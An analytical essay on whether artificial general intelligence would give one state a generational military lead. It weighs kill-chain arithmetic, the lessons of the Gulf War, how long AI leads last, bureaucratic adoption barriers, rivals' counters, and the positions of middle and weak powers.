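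The same article also contains many doubts. AGI might prevent some miscalculations but create an "artificial intelligence fog", because it is unpredictable and nobody has experience of using it in war. It might also make leaders overconfident. If a state did not dare to let AGI fire weapons, AGI would deter its enemies much less. The article is weak evidence of Chinese policy, because its English translator found no visible follow-up and Chinese military writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 moved on to practical matters such as procurement.

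The best-known American version is Aschenbrenner (2024), which also predicts that nuclear deterrence will fail. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and that within years other militaries would be "hopelessly outclassed". Amadori and colleagues call this kind of view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that AI will take over AI research, so the leader will improve faster and faster and nobody will be able to catch up. On this view, the leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons that let it disable its rivals' defences with little harm to itself.

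However, he is writing about superintelligence, which he expects soon after AGI. An AI that only equalled skilled people would give its owner a very large, fast and cheap staff, but no ideas that such people could not have. The case for a generational gap is therefore weaker if AGI does not soon produce something better.

### How far the gains multiply

AGI would help with every step of the kill chain, though much more with some than with others. To destroy a target, an attacker has to find it, get a weapon past the defences and hit it. If the chances of success at these steps are 50, 20 and 30 per cent, the chance of destroying the target is 3 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3). The table shows how changing some of these numbers affects the result.

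| Situation | Find | Get past defences | Hit | Destroy the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3% |
| Every step improves by half | 75% | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| Much better finding and guidance | 80% | 20% | 75% | 12% |
| Perfect finding and guidance | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Much better finding and guidance, stronger defences | 80% | 5% | 75% | 3% |

The second row supports the advocates, because the attacker destroys more than three times as many targets even though no step improves by more than half. Someone who judged each improvement separately might think that none of them mattered.

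Multiplying these improvements can raise the overall probability of success only so far, because the probability at each stage cannot exceed 100 per cent. Much better target finding and guidance raise the overall probability from 3 to 12 per cent. Perfect finding and guidance would raise it only to 20 per cent, because the defences would still stop four out of five weapons.

The same multiplication can also help the defender. In the last row, the attacker keeps its much better finding and guidance, but the defender stops 95 per cent of the weapons instead of 80, which cancels the attacker's two improvements. The defender may not need AGI to do this, because cheap interceptors and more guns could be enough.

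The size of the gap also depends on how good the rival's narrow AI is. A rival without AGI may still have drones guided by narrow AI that hit 75 per cent of the time, as Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance reportedly do. With the other chances unchanged, it would destroy 7.5 per cent of its targets. A state whose AGI raised the chance of finding a target to 80 per cent would destroy 12 per cent, or 1.6 times as many as its rival instead of four times as many. Weisiger, the political scientist who doubts that AGI would allow a disarming nuclear strike, similarly argues that armies could have many of the benefits of fast AI well before AGI. A rival that used narrow AI well would therefore already have some of them.

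### What the Gulf War shows

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. The coalition had guided weapons, better sensors and tank sights, and early stealth aircraft. Iraq could understand all of this technology, but the coalition still destroyed its large, dug-in army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. He suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

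The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War sent 795,000 troops and lost 240, or fewer than one in 3,000, according to Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). Most published forecasts of its losses had been more than ten times too high. After the war, many American planners concluded that precision strikes and better information had caused a revolution in warfare.

Stephen Biddle, an American defence analyst, thinks they misread it. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard fought back. This contradicts the popular explanation that aircraft had destroyed Iraq's equipment or its soldiers' will to fight before the ground war began. In the battle of 73 Easting, three troops of American cavalry wiped out a Republican Guard brigade. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle.

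The other popular explanation, that American tanks were better, does not fit the US Marines' losses. The Marines mainly used M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights and modern armour of the Army's M1A1s. They still lost fewer tanks than the Army, even though some of the Iraqi armoured divisions they met fought back.

Biddle argues that skill and technology together produced the coalition's one-sided victory over Iraq. The Iraqis made mistakes that exposed them, which let coalition weapons perform as well as they did on a test range. Many earlier armies had fought as badly as Iraq's without losing so one-sidedly, because their enemies did not have such weapons. But he thinks that without the Iraqi mistakes, coalition casualties would probably have matched or exceeded the forecasts despite the coalition's technology.

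Biddle (2006), in *Military Power*, extends this argument to a century of land warfare. Since about 1918, the best armies have survived modern firepower by using cover, spreading out, moving in small independent units, combining different weapons and keeping reserves. He calls this the "modern system". As weapons have become deadlier, armies that cannot fight this way have fallen further behind those that can. But when both sides have mastered it, new technology has changed the results of battles surprisingly little. His evidence includes case studies, statistics and a computer simulation that refought 73 Easting with seven changes to the technology and tactics. He reports that the simulation's results supported his theory.

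If Biddle is right, the Gulf War shows what better technology can do to an army that fights badly, so it is weak evidence about a war between the United States and China. China's armed forces may also have drawn the wrong lesson from it. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) notes that although Chinese military documents call for better personnel, they treat the war mainly as a lesson about joint operations and a technological revolution.

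AGI could weaken Biddle's argument, however, because it could supply skill as well as technology. A good tank crew needs years of training, but an army could copy a good AI controller into every vehicle within days. If only one side had such a controller, it would lead in both skill and technology, the combination that Biddle thinks produced the result of 1991. But a badly trained army with a copy of a similar model might stop making the mistakes that ruined the Iraqis.

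His evidence also leaves out war at sea, where fleets have no hills or buildings to hide behind, and a war over Taiwan would depend largely on ships, aircraft and missiles. Even on land, the modern system depends on hiding, so sensors that found most hidden troops would weaken it. AGI might improve sensing that much, but the other side could use AI to improve its decoys.

### How long a lead would last

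American military advantages used to last a long time. According to Foreign Affairs, the United States held major leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons but will have no such advantage in drones and AI. One reason is that governments developed stealth aircraft in secret, whereas private companies develop AI and sell it worldwide. Some also publish their models' parameters for anyone to download.

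These open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag in cybersecurity, which matters more to armed forces, was six to seven months. Both estimates leave out the stronger models that companies have not released, so they may understate the lead of a government with access to them.

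Theft could shorten a lead further. A model's parameters are a file, and a spy who copied it would immediately give a rival the same model. The CNAS study of superpowers and AGI advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and China could prepare to do the same to the United States.

A rival cannot download computing power, though. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen AI team, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much as Chinese ones. In November, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. That compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests the difference is still large.

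If two states had the same AI model, the one with 14 times as much computing power could run 14 times as many copies. In the research model from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that would raise its research effort about sixfold if both states had the same laboratories and equipment. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a tenfold advantage in computing would let a country make discoveries decisively faster. Extra copies may matter less for running a battle, because once a headquarters has enough to plan its operations, another million might add little.

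### Three months at ten times the speed

Advocates of the generational gap can reasonably reply that even a short lead could matter, because AGI could speed up the leader's progress during it. If research went ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of ordinary progress. Pruet and colleagues describe tenfold faster research as a century of military science every decade, and they point out that no military organisation has experience coping with that pace.

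| Lead | Research twice as fast | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 7 months | 14 months | About 6 years | About 58 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 200 years |

The first column is closest to what has been measured so far. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though that estimate covers only software research at one company.

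Fighter aircraft give an idea of how much progress makes a generation. The F-15 entered American service in 1976, and its successor, the F-22, followed 29 years later, in 2005. If research went ten times as fast as usual, a state would need a lead of almost three years to get a generation ahead. A three-month lead would be enough only if research went more than 100 times as fast.

These figures are for research, and developing weapons takes longer. In the missile programme described earlier, making the thinking ten times faster made the whole programme only 2.2 times as fast. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth less than seven months of ordinary weapons development. The larger figures in the table are more plausible for cyberweapons and new software in drones the state already owns.

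The dominance doctrine also assumes that the leader pulls further ahead. Whether that happens depends on how progress speeds up. If the ability of both sides' AI doubled every three months, a rival three months behind would always have half the leader's ability. The leader's relative advantage would grow only if each doubling took less time than the one before. It would then grow fastest just before progress hit a limit, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, after which the rival could start to catch up.

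The leading state might also fail to recognise its lead. CNAS considers a phase in which one superpower has AGI and the other does not, but warns that this phase may have no clear beginning or end if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government unsure whether its laboratories had built AGI might spend much of a three-month lead finding out.

### Turning a model into a military force

An army also has to change how it works before AGI can help it much. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that how fast an army adopts a technology depends on money and on how much it has to reorganise. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls it an "innovation fallacy" to think that inventing a technology matters more than spreading its use.

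Steckler builds on their work and finds eight barriers to AI in the American armed forces: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, the difficulty of fitting new systems into units, and the need for human oversight. As an example of how slowly the Army changes, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, notes that it took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

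The Army's drones are a more serious example. In 2006 an American aviation brigade in Iraq began pairing drones with Apache helicopters. Its commander said this raised the mission success rate from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The Army later attached an ageing drone, the Shadow, to its helicopter squadrons rather than building new units around that result. The Shadow could not keep up with the Apaches, and some units left theirs at home when they went to war, but the programme lasted until 2025. The Army already owned the technology and had evidence that it worked, so a cleverer machine would not have removed the main obstacle.

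AGI could lower some of these barriers by writing training courses, drafting contracts and finding faults before a test flight. Building trust would probably take longer. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Even if an AGI had explained the update clearly, he would still have had to risk his ship on it.

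Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers. Ukraine cut its approval time for new unmanned systems from 1–2 years to as little as two weeks. The United States can also move quickly when a weapon is simple. The maker of the LUCAS drone won its contract in summer 2025, and American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. But even in an emergency, factories and supplies of parts take time to build and new systems are complicated to fit into a large force, so a war might end before the changes took effect.

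*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) compares three ways of adopting military AI. Western governments put legality, accountability and reliability first, and their programmes typically take five to ten years. Russia tests weapons in battle, accepts more failures and changes designs within weeks. China passes commercial AI to its armed forces through permanent channels, and the state sets standards and supports industry. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately because its system of volunteers, small firms and engineers working beside the troops depends on a threat to the country's existence.

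A slower bureaucracy could easily cancel a short lead in AGI. Suppose state A gets AGI three months before state B, but A takes five years to field a new weapon and B takes two. Counting from when A gets AGI, B fields its weapon after 27 months and A after 60, so B is ahead by almost three years.

Ruzic's ranking of the three models is less well supported than the point about time. He argues that Russia's methods have made its forces more lethal than Western abundance would have. His main evidence is the Lancet drone, which costs $30,000 to $35,000 and often destroys equipment worth millions. But its 77.7 per cent hit rate is Russia's own claim, and the Lancet has not won Russia the war. China's system has not been tested in war, so the evidence about it comes from exercises and official writing. It might turn out to have bureaucratic problems as bad as the Pentagon's.

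### How a rival could respond

A weaker side can respond to AGI without having AGI. Weisiger points out that opponents in war quickly learn to be unpredictable, which limits what even a perfect intelligence can achieve. Suppose a defender has three roads to guard and only one mobile reserve, and places the reserve by rolling a die. The attacker will run into it one time in three, however well its AGI reasons, unless better sensors find the reserve first.

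His historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The main German force came through the Ardennes while the Allies sent troops into the Low Countries. The plan worked, but if the Allies had recognised it sooner and sent those troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have identified this plan as Germany's best option, but the plan could still have failed.

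Weisiger also expects a new military AGI to have blind spots, because present AI solves hard problems but fails unexpectedly at easy ones. An enemy would deliberately look for those failures. Even with the best plan an AGI could find, an attacker would also lose many soldiers and machines against troops who had dug in, spread out and kept reserves.

Pruet and colleagues describe a way better planning could matter much more than this suggests. Some choices look good at first and turn out badly only several moves later, as when an army advances along a road where the enemy can later cut off its fuel. If the danger appears only at the sixth move, a planner who looks five moves ahead will miss it, but one who looks six ahead will avoid it. In such cases a small difference in foresight can decide the campaign, and the side with more foresight can set traps that the other cannot recognise.

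This argument is strong when both sides know the same facts. In war, though, each further move is harder to predict, because trucks break down, orders arrive late and the enemy makes mistakes. A defender can also protect itself against traps it cannot see, for example by keeping spare fuel and a second road open. These precautions tie up resources even if no trap exists, so a side with better foresight could weaken its opponent just by making it cautious.

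Rivals can also narrow a lead by copying. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that neither side had gained a decisive edge from drones in Ukraine by 2023, partly because each quickly adopted what worked for the other. Ukraine pioneered the use of racing drones as weapons, and by summer 2023 Russia was using them against Ukraine's counteroffensive. Both sides could buy the parts commercially, but Ukraine could not fully match Russia's larger military drones, which needed specialised technology. If the same pattern held, rivals would soon copy cheap drones with AGI-written software, while new sensors or missiles would give the leader a longer advantage.

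Finally, the leader would have to keep replacing the weapons it lost. Weisiger expects an enemy to concentrate on countering whatever gives the other side its advantage, as both armies in Ukraine have done by using jamming and nets against drones. Few systems would survive long in a war between equals, so the rate of production would limit what an army with AGI could do. Weisiger also expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. If he is right, the leader might become almost impossible to invade but still be unable to conquer anyone else.

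### From winning battles to getting results

A state could have a generational advantage on the battlefield and still not get what it wants. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military power. Countries with nuclear weapons have often struggled in wars against countries without them. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States won almost every exchange but did not achieve its political aims.

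Rong and Hu say AGI might remove this obstacle. It could fabricate evidence, shape public opinion before a war and change people's will to fight, perhaps without bloodshed. They ask whether small and weak countries would still have a chance.

Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or voters to act against their most important interests. He thinks AGI propaganda might even strengthen resistance, because people who knew that the occupier had an AGI could dismiss anything in the occupier's favour, even if true, as propaganda. This argument is plausible for a population that already hates the occupier, but less reassuring about the months before a war, when people may not know that anyone is trying to influence them.

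Some political aims, such as sinking a fleet, seizing an island or destroying a factory, do not require the consent of local people. Military superiority achieves these aims much more directly than it changes another country's government. A lead in AGI would therefore be worth more to a state with limited aims.

### Equal rivals, middle powers and weak states

Whether a gap opens also depends on the leader's opponent. Between the United States and China, a generational gap seems unlikely unless AGI speeds up research enormously or one side keeps a lead for years. Both countries have strong AI companies and capable armed forces and spies. Their nuclear weapons also limit what either could do with a conventional victory. America's advantage in computing power and China's in manufacturing might partly cancel out.

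A lead too small to open a generational gap could still decide a war between the two countries, for instance by letting one of two equal fleets fire first. In a war over Taiwan, a modest advantage in the first hours may matter more than the long-term difference between their technologies.

Middle powers, meaning countries such as Britain, Japan or Poland that have good armed forces but no leading AI company, may have more to lose, because they can contest a conventional battle today and might not be able to later. Pruet and colleagues warn that if the most important abilities require far more computing power than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could afford them. Other countries would then risk "military irrelevancy" unless international agreements protected them.

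If progress is less expensive, a middle power could run an open-weight model a few months behind the best, and its trained forces could use it well. It would need its own data centres and would depend on companies continuing to publish their models. It could instead rent AGI from an ally, though Ukraine's trouble with SpaceX's satellite links shows the risk of relying on a foreign supplier in wartime. The ally's own forces could also close the gap by fighting alongside it.

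Most weak states already face a generational gap. Weisiger thinks the 2003 Iraq War showed that an unprepared army should not fight a conventional battle against an elite one. AGI would widen that gap but change the result less, because unprepared armies would lose anyway. Weak states can still make a victory expensive, as Iran did with its missiles and drones.

AI may make some weak states and armed groups more dangerous. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, find that AI tools tested in battle are already spreading, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange what they learn. Weak states' access to advanced AI will depend partly on open-weight models. Attacks can multiply quickly once a weapon is cheap. Mexican cartels made 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. But Kempkey and colleagues say that such groups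 have so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI. A group that learns to kill many more people this way may still be unable to hold a town against a regular army.

A generational gap could open most easily between two neighbours that are equally strong today. Suppose a great power supplies one of them with AGI, computing power and drones, and nobody supplies the other. The first could gain an advantage in a year or two that it could not have built alone in decades. The second would have neither the industry to catch up nor a nuclear deterrent. The supplier could end the advantage by cutting off access.
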